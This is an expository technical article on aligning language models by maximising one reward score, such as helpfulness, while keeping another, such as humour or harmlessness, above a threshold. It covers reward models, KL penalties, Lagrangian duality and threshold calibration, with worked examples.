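# Maximising one preference score while holding another above a threshold in language models, and how the results are judged

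## Two properties, one to raise and one to keep above a level

Replies from a language model vary in how helpful, harmless, funny and faithful to a source text they are. Alignment, the work of fitting a model's behaviour to what people want, often involves two such properties. One family of methods makes the score for one property as high as possible while keeping the score for the other at or above a set level.

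Suppose someone asks a model how to get red wine out of a white shirt. The model could tell them to blot the stain, cover it with salt, rinse it in cold water and wash the shirt, which is helpful but not funny. It could instead suggest pouring the rest of the bottle over the shirt and calling it burgundy, which is mildly funny but unhelpful. Or it could give the washing steps and add that folded arms will hide the stain until the party ends. A person who wants help with a little humour will choose the third answer, even if the plain list is clearer and the burgundy joke is funnier. The task is then to raise helpfulness while keeping humour above a set level. The score for helpfulness is the *primary score*, the score for humour is the *constrained score*, and the level that humour has to reach is the *threshold*.

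### Policies, reward models and the KL penalty

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text written so far. Researchers call the distribution $\pi$ the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions, which here are tokens. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, score only the completed reply, as is usual. This is awkward for humour, because a joke has no score until its punchline is written. A method that steers the text during writing therefore has to estimate the final score from an unfinished reply.

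The score itself comes from a *reward model*, a second network that learns from human comparisons. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Nobody writes down a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the numbers by assuming that each reply has a hidden score $r$ and that only the difference between two scores matters:

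$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two replies have equal scores, annotators are equally likely to prefer either one. With a lead of one point, the higher-scoring reply is preferred about 73% of the time, and with a lead of two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) write this as minimising $-\mathbb{E}[\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))]$, where $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one.

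Developers often train a separate reward model for each of the two properties. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) gives one reason, which is that a single reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness did not consistently match the specialised ones. However, the model trained on harmlessness beat the model trained on helpfulness on adversarial tests of helpfulness, which penalise replies that look helpful but are imprecise. A "helpfulness score" therefore reflects what a particular network learned from a particular set of comparisons.

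Since the reward model only approximates what people want, a policy optimised hard against it can drift towards replies that score well and read badly. This is *overoptimisation*. The standard safeguard keeps the policy near a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model after training on example replies and before any optimisation against scores. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy has moved:

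$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If the new policy makes some reply ten times as probable as the reference model did, the logarithm for that reply is about 2.3. The *KL penalty* is the divergence multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$ and subtracted from the expected reward. Zhou and colleagues credit it with keeping replies varied and holding off overoptimisation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller penalties to more reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors. It also writes the problem as maximising reward while keeping the divergence below a limit $\varepsilon$. So researchers use both penalties and limits even when they are dealing with only one property.

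### The constraint beside the weighted sum

Let $r_1$ be the primary score, $r_2$ the constrained score and $b$ the threshold. The most common way of handling both scores does without a threshold and adds them up with weights:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(1-w)\,r_1(x,y) + w\,r_2(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

When the weight $w$ is 0, only helpfulness counts, and when it is 1, only humour does. Varying $w$ from 0 to 1 traces out a *Pareto front*, the set of trade-offs at which neither score can rise without the other falling. Zhou and colleagues train a separate model for each weighting, while Lee and colleagues train a single model that takes the weights from its prompt, in phrases such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".

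The constrained problem drops $w$ and adds a condition:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_1(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[r_2(x,y)\big] \ge b$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest helpfulness, minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model, among all policies whose replies average at least $b$ for humour. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) state the general version in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. It allows any number of constrained scores, each with its own minimum, and uses a weighted sum of the scores to be raised. When the constrained score is a cost, such as the harmfulness score from a *cost model*, the inequality reverses. For instance, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets an upper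 limit on expected harmfulness.

Some invented scores for the three wine-stain replies show how the two formulations behave.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Humour | Sum at w = 0.2 | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing steps only | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Burgundy joke only | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Steps with a joke | 7 | 5 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 |

With a humour weight of 0.2, the weighted sum picks the dry reply; with 0.8, the useless one; and with 0.5, the one the person wanted. Whoever sets the weight has to decide how much helpfulness a point of humour is worth, and few people have a view on that. Requiring a humour score of at least 4 rules out the dry reply, and the choice is then the more helpful of the other two.

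That is how the threshold works if it applies to each reply, but in the formula it applies to the average. If we ignore the KL penalty and let the policy choose among the three replies at random, the best policy gives the steps with a joke three times in four and the dry steps the rest of the time. Average humour is then exactly 4, so the constraint holds even though a quarter of the people asking get no joke. Average helpfulness is 7.5, compared with 7 if the policy always gave the steps with a joke.

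A policy can meet a threshold on its average score while some of its replies fall below it. This matters little for humour but a good deal for harmfulness, because those replies may be dangerous. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) replaces the average with a condition on each example. In its safety task, the probability of a refusal has to stay above a threshold for every unsafe prompt. Such conditions can be hard to apply because prompts differ in what they allow. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) analysed large numbers of sampled replies and concluded that the prompt restricts which combinations of scores a model can reach. For example, a threshold on average humour lets a joke about a wine stain make up for a serious reply about a drug overdose, whereas a threshold for every prompt would require a joke even about the overdose,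 where there is no room for one.

Thresholds are also more sensitive than weights to how a reward model's scores are set. The Bradley–Terry model predicts preferences from the differences between scores, so adding five points to every humour score leaves its predictions unchanged. It also doesn't change which policy has the highest weighted sum, because every policy gains the same amount. But it makes a threshold of 4 much easier to meet, so "at least 4" has a meaning only for a particular reward model.

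Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object more broadly to weighted sums in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*. They argue that adding up the scores assumes different objectives can be reliably reduced to a single signal, and may ignore conflicts between them. They propose a game in which each objective contributes a bounded incentive to the choice of the next token. A threshold only partly meets their objection, because solving the constrained problem still produces a weight on $r_2$, the Lagrange multiplier, although nobody has to choose it by hand.

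### Three pairs of properties

Three pairs recur in this literature, and Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, the paper that introduced the threshold method SITAlign, use all of them. They pair helpfulness with harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety research, and helpfulness with humour on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues. On Summarize-from-Feedback, a dataset of human judgements of summaries, they pair summary quality with faithfulness, meaning that a summary adds nothing its source does not support. In each pair the first property is the primary score and the second has the threshold. (The paper's own terms are "baseline reward" and "target reward".)

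HH stands for helpful and harmless, so humour is a later addition to that dataset and its score comes from outside it. *UniARM* (2026) uses the same 160,000 dialogues and scores helpfulness, harmlessness and humour with three separate open-source reward models.

The pairs conflict in different ways, so a method that does well on one pair still has to be tested on the others. When Lee and colleagues trained a model mostly on near-equal weights, it covered the trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness well enough. With the same training, the range of trade-offs between humour and helpfulness collapsed, and the model recovered that range only when training favoured lopsided weights.

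To compare methods, researchers usually show a strong language model such as GPT-4 two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better on a given property. They then report the win-tie rate, the share of prompts on which the new method's reply wins or draws.

### Why a level might be enough

The argument for a threshold is that some properties matter only up to a point. For example, adding a fourth joke to advice about laundry does not improve it, and making an already harmless reply more cautious helps little and may make it less useful. Pushing hard on one score often lowers the other, so raising the constrained score past the point where it matters can lower the primary score for no benefit.

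In a small experiment, *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* sampled replies to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts from the open model Zephyr-7B-β and scored them with a reward model for harmlessness. The scores ran from −36 to 0 and were split into six equal bands, with the same number of replies in each. GPT-4 then judged which replies were harmless. The share it judged harmless rose with the score and was over 90% among replies scoring −12 or higher. The paper concludes that reaching a level such as −12 is enough and that maximising the score is unnecessary.

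The result fits the idea of a level above which most replies are acceptable. It gives weaker support to the claim that raising the score further has no value, because as many as one in ten replies above that level may still have been harmful, and whether that is acceptable depends on the user and the question. The experiment also tested only harmlessness. It seems plausible that more humour helps only up to a point, though that point surely varies between readers. Faithfulness looks like the hardest case, because one invented fact can spoil a summary and it is not obvious how much faithfulness would be enough.

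### Satisficing, and what Simon meant by it

Chehade and colleagues trace their approach to Herbert Simon, who in 1956 gave the name *satisficing* to accepting an option that is good enough. Simon doubted that people or animals have the information and computing power to find the best option, so he looked for simpler rules they could follow. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reduce his basic rule to three steps. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level, then searches until finding the first alternative that meets it. If none does within a fixed period, the decision-maker adjusts the level and keeps searching.

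Simon thought it realistic for people to hold a separate acceptable level for each attribute. A house buyer may have one for price, another for floor size and another for location, without ever combining them into a single figure. Thresholds on humour or harmlessness closely resemble these levels. The main attraction of both is that nobody has to decide how much of one attribute a gain in another is worth.

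Simon's buyer takes the first house that is good enough on every count, whereas the constrained problem is to find the *most* helpful policy among all those that are funny enough. It keeps the maximisation that Simon wanted to avoid, applies it to the primary score, and adds a condition. Economists often model bounded rationality as optimisation under constraints, but those constraints represent limits on deciding, such as time and effort, rather than a second goal.

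The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives this arrangement a more exact name, "hybrid optimization-satisficing". Machine-learning engineers use it when they have several metrics and no sound way to combine them. They might maximise a classifier's accuracy while setting acceptable levels for its false positives and running time. This approach is closer to the task than Simon's own rule, as is a later model of choice by Manzini, Mariotti and Tyson, which Artinger and colleagues describe. In that model, a person first keeps the options that are good enough and then, if more than one is left, maximises among them.

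Evidence that people satisfice gives the threshold methods only limited support. It shows that people stop searching early, but not that they want helpfulness maximised once a reply is funny enough. A model that followed Simon's rule literally would draw replies one at a time and return the first that was both helpful enough and funny enough, even if the next one would have been better.

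## Turning the threshold into a weight: the Lagrangian

Checking policies one by one can't solve the constrained problem, because there are infinitely many of them. The usual approach is to replace the condition on humour with a penalty for breaking it, weighted by the Lagrange multiplier. With the right multiplier, the policy that does best under the penalty also solves the original problem. The derivation here is for one constraint, and *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives it for any number.

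### From a condition to a charge

For a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrangian of a policy is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r_1] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[r_2] - b\big)$$

The Lagrangian adds $\lambda/2$ to a policy's objective when its mean humour is half a point above the threshold, and subtracts $\lambda/2$ when it is half a point below.

Each policy can be scored by the lowest value this total takes over all $\lambda \ge 0$. If the policy meets the threshold, $\lambda = 0$ gives the lowest value, so the score is the original objective. If it misses, the total falls without limit as $\lambda$ grows, so the score is minus infinity. The policy with the highest score is therefore the solution of the constrained problem.

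Now let the opponent choose $\lambda$ first. The *dual function* $D(\lambda)$ is the highest total that any policy can reach for that $\lambda$. It is never lower than the constrained optimum, because the policy that solves the constrained problem is one of the policies considered and its bonus cannot be negative. The opponent's best choice is the $\lambda$ that minimises $D$, written $\lambda^*$. If $D(\lambda^*)$ equals the constrained optimum, the order of play makes no difference, and we can look for one number instead of a policy.

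### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

With $\lambda$ fixed, the term $-\lambda b$ is the same for every policy and drops out. What remains is to maximise the average of the combined score $s_\lambda = r_1 + \lambda r_2$, minus the KL penalty, and we can do this separately for each prompt. The best policy turns out to be

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s_\lambda(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)}, \qquad Z_\lambda(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s_\lambda(x,y)/\beta}$$

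To see why, take logarithms, solve for $s_\lambda$, and substitute the result into the objective of an arbitrary competitor $q$. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[s_\lambda] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $q$. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ and $\pi_\lambda$ are the same distribution. So $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique optimum.

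The solution multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by $\exp(\text{combined score}/\beta)$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If one reply scores $\beta$ points more than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of about 2.7. A reply that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its combined score.

### One number left to find

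The identity also supplies the value of the maximum, $\beta \log Z_\lambda(x)$. Averaging over prompts and putting the threshold back gives the dual function in closed form:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(r_1 + \lambda r_2)/\beta}\big]\Big] - \lambda b$$

Its first two derivatives are

$$D'(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r_2] - b, \qquad D''(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(r_2 \mid x)\big]$$

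Differentiating the logarithm gives an average of $r_2$ in which each reply is weighted in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{s_\lambda/\beta}$, and those weights are the probabilities under $\pi_\lambda$. The slope of $D$ is therefore mean humour minus the threshold. The second derivative is the rate at which mean humour rises with the multiplier. This rate is high when the replies to a prompt differ a lot in humour and the KL coefficient is small, and it is zero when all the replies to each prompt are equally funny.

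A variance cannot be negative, so $D$ is convex (bowl-shaped) and mean humour never falls as $\lambda$ grows, which is why binary search can find $\lambda^*$. The search starts at $\lambda = 0$. If mean humour already reaches the threshold there, the constraint has no effect and $\lambda^* = 0$. Otherwise, the search finds a multiplier large enough to push mean humour above the threshold, then repeatedly halves the interval between zero and that multiplier, each time keeping the half in which mean humour crosses the threshold. Twenty rounds shrink the interval about a millionfold. At $\lambda^*$, either the multiplier is zero or mean humour equals the threshold, a property called *complementary slackness*.

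Every average in $D$ is over replies from the reference model, so one can sample and score replies once, then reuse the scores for each candidate multiplier and threshold. Huang and colleagues do this with 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF data. They find $\lambda^*$ before training the language model once on the combined score. The estimate gets less reliable as $\lambda$ grows, because a few rare, very funny replies then receive most of the weight in the averages. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, which uses the same dual function to steer generation, the bound on the estimation error grows exponentially with the largest multiplier the search allows.

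### Three replies, worked through

Suppose the reference model gives three replies with equal probability. Their scores for helpfulness and humour are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and $\beta = 1$.

Without a constraint, the probabilities are in the ratio $e^2 : e : 1$, or about 67%, 24% and 9%. Mean helpfulness is 1.58 and mean humour is 0.42.

If we now require mean humour of at least 1, the combined scores at $\lambda = 1$ are all 2, so the exponential factors cancel and each reply keeps its probability of one third. Mean humour is then exactly 1, so $\lambda^* = 1$. Mean helpfulness is also 1, and subtracting the KL penalty of zero gives the dual value, $D(1) = \log e^2 - 1 = 1$. The best policy is therefore the reference model, so the humour requirement removes all the helpfulness gained by optimising. The mean meets the threshold even though a third of the replies contain no humour.

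| Humour threshold | Multiplier | Replies with no humour | Mean helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 or less | 0 | 67% | 1.58 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 47% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.83 | 12% | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | 3.38 | 0.8% | 0.1 |
| 2 | none | 0% | 0 |

Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that the multiplier equals the rate at which the best achievable objective changes as the constraint tightens. At a humour threshold of 1, raising the threshold by 0.01 points lowers the best achievable objective by about 0.01 points. At 1.9, the same increase lowers it by more than three times as much.

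The last row shows why nearly every paper in this area assumes *Slater's condition*, which requires that some policy score strictly above the threshold. A policy can meet a threshold of 2 only by always giving the third reply. The exponential formula gives every reply some positive probability at any finite $\lambda$, so the search would keep raising the multiplier forever. Slater's condition excludes this case and, in a convex problem, guarantees that the dual and constrained problems have the same optimal value and that some finite multiplier attains it. Above 2, no policy meets the threshold, and the multiplier again grows without limit.

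The multiplier climbs the same way in real models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* tightened a limit on expected harmfulness for a Llama model with three billion parameters. The multiplier was 0 at a limit of −3, 0.6 at −4 and 17.4 at −4.5, and at −5 there was no solution. A very large multiplier is therefore a sign that the threshold is close to the strictest one the model can meet.

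### The same policies, reached by another route

The policy $\pi_{\lambda^*}$ solves the threshold problem and also maximises $r_1 + \lambda^* r_2$ minus the KL penalty. Starting with a weighted sum and choosing $\lambda^*$ as the weight on humour would therefore have given the same model. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove more generally that in a convex problem with valid multipliers, the constrained solution also optimises a weighted sum.

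Conversely, the best policy for a given weight solves the threshold problem with $b = m$, where $m$ is that policy's mean humour. If another policy had mean humour of at least $m$ and did better on helpfulness minus the penalty, it would also have a better weighted sum, so the first policy would not be the best for that weight. This half of the argument does not require convexity.

The half that leads from a threshold to a weight does need it. Suppose we plot every policy as a point, with mean humour on the horizontal axis and helpfulness minus the KL penalty on the vertical one. Choosing a weight $\lambda$ means sliding a straight line of slope $-\lambda$ up the plot until it last touches a point. If the upper edge of the plot bulges outwards everywhere, some line touches it at every point along it. The edge bulges this way if we allow every distribution over replies, because we can mix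 any two policies by tossing a coin. The mixture's mean scores are the averages of the two policies' scores, and its divergence from the reference model is at most the average of theirs.

The usual weighted sum gives helpfulness a weight of $1-w$ and humour a weight of $w$. To match a multiplier of $\lambda$, we need to set $w = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and also reduce the KL coefficient from $\beta$ to $\beta/(1+\lambda)$. In the three-reply example, a threshold of 1.9 corresponds to $w = 0.77$ with a KL coefficient of 0.23. If the coefficient stays at 1, even $w = 1$ brings mean humour only to 1.58. Someone who compared the two methods at the same $\beta$ might conclude that thresholds reach policies that weights cannot, when the difference comes from the threshold method's KL penalty being weaker relative to the rewards.

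The solution in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* has the form derived here, with the reference model's next-token probabilities multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of estimated scores, although the paper calls its approach "a significant departure" from methods that combine objectives with weights. A threshold changes how the weight is chosen, but in the convex setting it does not change which policies can be reached. So when a threshold method beats a weighted sum in an experiment, one of the first things to check is how the experimenters picked the weight.

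### What stating a level still buys

The equivalence means that a suitable weight exists, but finding that weight is most of the work, so I think the choice between a threshold and a weight still matters.

Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier under the requirement that it give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average to 70%. The 14 smallest left it at 54% or lower, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. With a multiplier that adjusted itself during training, 15 of 20 step sizes hit the target, at 84% accuracy against 74% for the nearest fixed weight. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a good fixed weight, but each trial requires a full training run. Language models take far more compute to train than this classifier, which strengthens the case for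 adjusting the multiplier during training. The precomputed dual function weakens that case, because with it the search takes little compute.

It is also easier to hold someone to a threshold than to a weight. A finished model either meets "mean harmfulness below −4" or doesn't, and relaxing that threshold is a visible decision. Lowering a weight from 0.6 to 0.5 also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

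The weight needed to reach a given level also varies between prompts. If the example had a second prompt whose replies scored (4, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2), each extra point of humour would lower helpfulness by two points. A mean humour of 1 would then require a weight of 2 on that prompt, and the first prompt's weight of 1 would give a mean humour of only 0.42.

Whether the weight should adapt in this way depends on what the user wants. With a separate threshold of 1 on each prompt, mean helpfulness across the two is 1.5. With one threshold on the overall average, both prompts share a multiplier of 1.5 and mean helpfulness rises to 1.66, because more of the humour comes from the first prompt (1.32, against 0.68 from the second), where it reduces helpfulness less. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* imposes its thresholds at every step of writing, so its multiplier can change from token to token.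 The method still maximises a weighted sum at each step, but there may be no single fixed weight that reproduces its behaviour.

Methods such as Safe RLHF adjust the weight during training, raising it while the model breaks the limit and lowering it when the model meets the limit by a margin.

A threshold does not suit every property. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend weights for soft preferences and for proxy scores with no clear cut-off. Harmlessness is a good candidate for a threshold on their account. Humour looks much more like a soft preference, and the reward model's humour score is a proxy for it.

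### Where the equivalence breaks

A real language model has a fixed number of parameters, so it cannot represent every distribution over replies. Averaging the parameters of two networks also does not average the probabilities of their replies. Li and colleagues point out that the problem is concave over all distributions but not in the network's parameters. The upper edge of the plot can then have dents, and a straight line resting on the edge does not touch the bottom of a dent.

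Ramirez and colleagues give a small example in which the goal is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below 0.5. The answer is $x = \pi/6$. Replacing the limit with a weighted term gives a new objective, $\cos x + c \sin x$. For any $c$ below 1, its minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1 and exceeds the limit. For any $c$ above 1, the minimum is at 0, where $\sin x$ is 0 and well below the limit. At $c = 1$ the two endpoints tie. No weight gives $\pi/6$, not even the correct Lagrange multiplier, about 0.58.

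Researchers disagree about how much this matters for language models. *Panacea* (2024) argues that weighted sums recover the whole Pareto front under practical assumptions, including that the set of achievable scores is convex and that a language model can represent the policies involved. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) treats the inability to reach dented regions as a fundamental limitation of fixed weights. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) makes the same criticism and searches for trade-offs with an evolutionary algorithm, which compares the scores separately instead of adding them up. How much the limitation matters depends on how closely the network can approximate the ideal distribution. A flexible network should leave only shallow dents, and a developer can bridge a dent in the average scores by running two models and choosing between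 them at random.

Dents are also a weaker argument for existing threshold methods than they seem, because a method that computes a multiplier and then optimises the combined score is solving a weighted sum. The threshold problem has a solution inside a dent, but such a method misses it, as any weighted sum would. In the cosine example, the plain updates did not converge, and Ramirez and colleagues reached the right answer only by damping the multiplier's movements during optimisation. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) reports that, for language models, iterative methods often fail to converge and methods that fix the multiplier in advance fall short of the optimum in parameter space.

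The equivalence fails when the condition applies to every reply, even if the policy can be any distribution. In the three-reply example, requiring every reply to have humour of at least 1 rules out the first. The best policy then gives the second reply 73% of the time and the third 27%, for a mean helpfulness of 0.73 and a mean humour of 1.27. No finite weight on humour produces this policy, because the exponential never reduces a probability to zero. A weight of about 1.4 gives the same two averages, but it still produces a reply with no humour 21% of the time.

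Developers can partly restore the threshold on individual replies by changing what they average. They can score each reply 1 if it is funny enough and 0 if it is not, and require a mean of at least 0.9. This is still a constraint on an average, so the whole derivation applies, with a finite multiplier of about 2.9. The weight now rewards a reply for passing the humour test, but not for being funnier than the test requires.

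## Where the threshold number comes from

A threshold is a point on a reward model's own scale, so it is useful only if a given score means the same thing from one prompt to the next. The usual way of training reward models doesn't ensure this.

### Equal scores on different prompts

Adding the same constant to every score leaves a Bradley–Terry model's predictions unchanged. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare replies to the same prompt. For any function $c$ of the prompt,

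$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+c(x)] - [r(x,y_2)+c(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Human comparisons therefore give no reason to prefer the scores $r(x,y)$ to the scores $r(x,y)+c(x)$. Suppose one person asks about the wine stain and another asks about appealing a parking fine. Two reward models then score the humour of a plain answer and a joking answer to each question.

| Prompt | Reply | Model A | Model B |
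|---|---|---|---|
| Wine stain | Plain | 1 | 4 |
| Wine stain | With a joke | 5 | 8 |
| Parking fine | Plain | 1 | −2 |
| Parking fine | With a joke | 5 | 2 |

Model B's scores are 3 higher than model A's for both answers about the wine stain and 3 lower for both answers about the parking fine. Both models predict that people will pick the joking answer as funnier 98% of the time, and they have the same training loss. With a threshold of 4, only the two joking answers pass under model A. Under model B, both wine answers pass, including the one without a joke, and both parking answers fail, including the one with a joke.

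The offsets do less damage if the threshold applies to the average over all prompts, because only the average offset matters. If half the prompts are about wine and half about parking, the offsets of +3 and −3 cancel. If three quarters are about wine, the average offset is 1.5, and a threshold of 4 on model B is only as strict as a threshold of 2.5 on model A. So a threshold tuned on one mix of prompts can become stricter or laxer on another. SITAlign applies its thresholds separately to each prompt, at every step of writing, so the full offset affects it.

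A real network scores every prompt with the same parameters, which probably makes the offsets less arbitrary than in the table, but nothing in the loss removes them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each of their reward models so that the starting policy's replies averaged zero. This makes the reward models comparable but leaves the differences between prompts. Subtracting the average score of the reference model's replies to each prompt would cancel $c(x)$ exactly. The threshold would then require an improvement on the reference model's usual reply, so a harmful reply could still pass if the usual one is, for example, a set of instructions for making a nerve agent.

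### Fixing zero with safety labels

Another remedy is to collect labels that give zero a meaning. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers judge harm in two ways. The workers first marked each reply safe or unsafe, and a reply counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked replies to the same prompt by harmlessness, separately from helpfulness. The cost model learns from both kinds of judgement. Let $y_+$ be the more harmful reply in a pair and $y_-$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be +1 for a reply marked unsafe and −1 for a reply marked safe. The loss is

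$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(C(x,y_+) - C(x,y_-))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_+ C(x,y_+)) + \log \sigma(s_- C(x,y_-))\big]$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the costs of more harmful replies above those of less harmful ones. The second term pushes the costs of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. For example, an unsafe reply with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to this term, while a safe reply with the same cost adds 2.13.

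Dai and colleagues also interpret the safety labels as comparisons. For each prompt, they imagine a reply exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and give it a cost of zero. Marking a real reply unsafe then means ranking it as more harmful than the imagined one. Nobody has to write the borderline reply, and because its cost is zero on every prompt, all prompts share a reference point.

The offset is no longer arbitrary, because adding 3 to every cost for one prompt leaves the first term unchanged but increases the loss on each safe reply. The labels determine the offset well only when a prompt has both safe and unsafe replies. If every reply to a question about baking bread is safe, lower costs always fit the labels slightly better, so −8 fits better than −4 and there is no clear point at which to stop. The sign of a cost is therefore easier to interpret than its size.

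On test data, the sign of the cost model's score matched the crowdworkers' label for 95.6% of replies in the first of three rounds of data collection, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. Accuracy fell when researchers began adding prompts they had written to provoke harmful replies, and the model then put about one reply in seven on the wrong side of zero. It ranked pairs correctly 74% to 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 66.5% of the time, so a much better ranking may not be possible with these labels.

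Even with a meaningful zero, someone still has to choose the threshold. Dai and colleagues would ideally require every reply to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they instead require the mean cost plus a constant $d$ to be at most zero, and use $d$ to control how often harmful replies occur. The right $d$ depends on how widely the costs vary. If the costs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, a mean of 0 would leave half of the replies above zero, a mean of −3 would leave 16%, and a mean of −6 would leave about 2%.

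### Using a judge to find an acceptable level

Most reward models come without safety labels, so their users have to work out afterwards what the scores mean. SITAlign's harmlessness threshold is based on an experiment that tried to do this, in which GPT-4 judged over 90% of replies scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* concludes that choosing a threshold "is not particularly challenging in practice". It recommends using GPT-4's judgements for a first estimate and human feedback, where available, to refine it.

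The experiment does support part of this, because the replies came from many prompts and the share that GPT-4 judged harmless rose with the score. Large offsets between prompts would have weakened or hidden that pattern. The calibration also turns an arbitrary number into a claim that others can check by sampling replies that score above −12 and counting the harmful ones.

The exact value of −12 has much less support. Each of the six bands held 20 replies, so the two bands above −12 held 40. If 36 of those 40 are harmless, the true share of harmless replies could plausibly be from 77% to 96%. The bands are also six points wide, and −12 is the boundary between two of them, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer it to −10 or −14. A rate pooled over prompts can also hide differences between prompts. For example, nearly every reply above −12 might be harmless on ordinary questions while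 a third are harmful on questions about weapons.

The score may not measure harmlessness alone. The paper describes the scorer as a harmlessness reward model, but a footnote identifies it as Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a general-purpose reward model. A reply could therefore score below −12 because it is muddled or unhelpful, even if it isn't dangerous.

The calibration also doesn't match the constraint. GPT-4 judged replies that each scored −12 or more, but SITAlign constrains the *expected* score, which is −12 even if half the replies score −2 and the other half −22.

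In its main experiments, the paper instead justifies its thresholds by aiming for a 50% win-tie rate on the constrained score, as judged by GPT-4. It reports that −12 achieves this for harmlessness and −0.5 for humour. Because this standard is relative, a method can meet it and still be dangerous if the comparison replies are mostly dangerous. The standard may also be needlessly strict if nearly all of those replies are safe. The 90% figure is closer to what a user would want to know, but the paper gives no such figure for humour.

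The calibration used replies from the Zephyr model before any optimisation against the score. Once training or guided generation pushes for high scores, the replies above −12 may differ from those in the calibration, so the 90% rate may not hold for them.

### Where a higher score stops meaning a better reply

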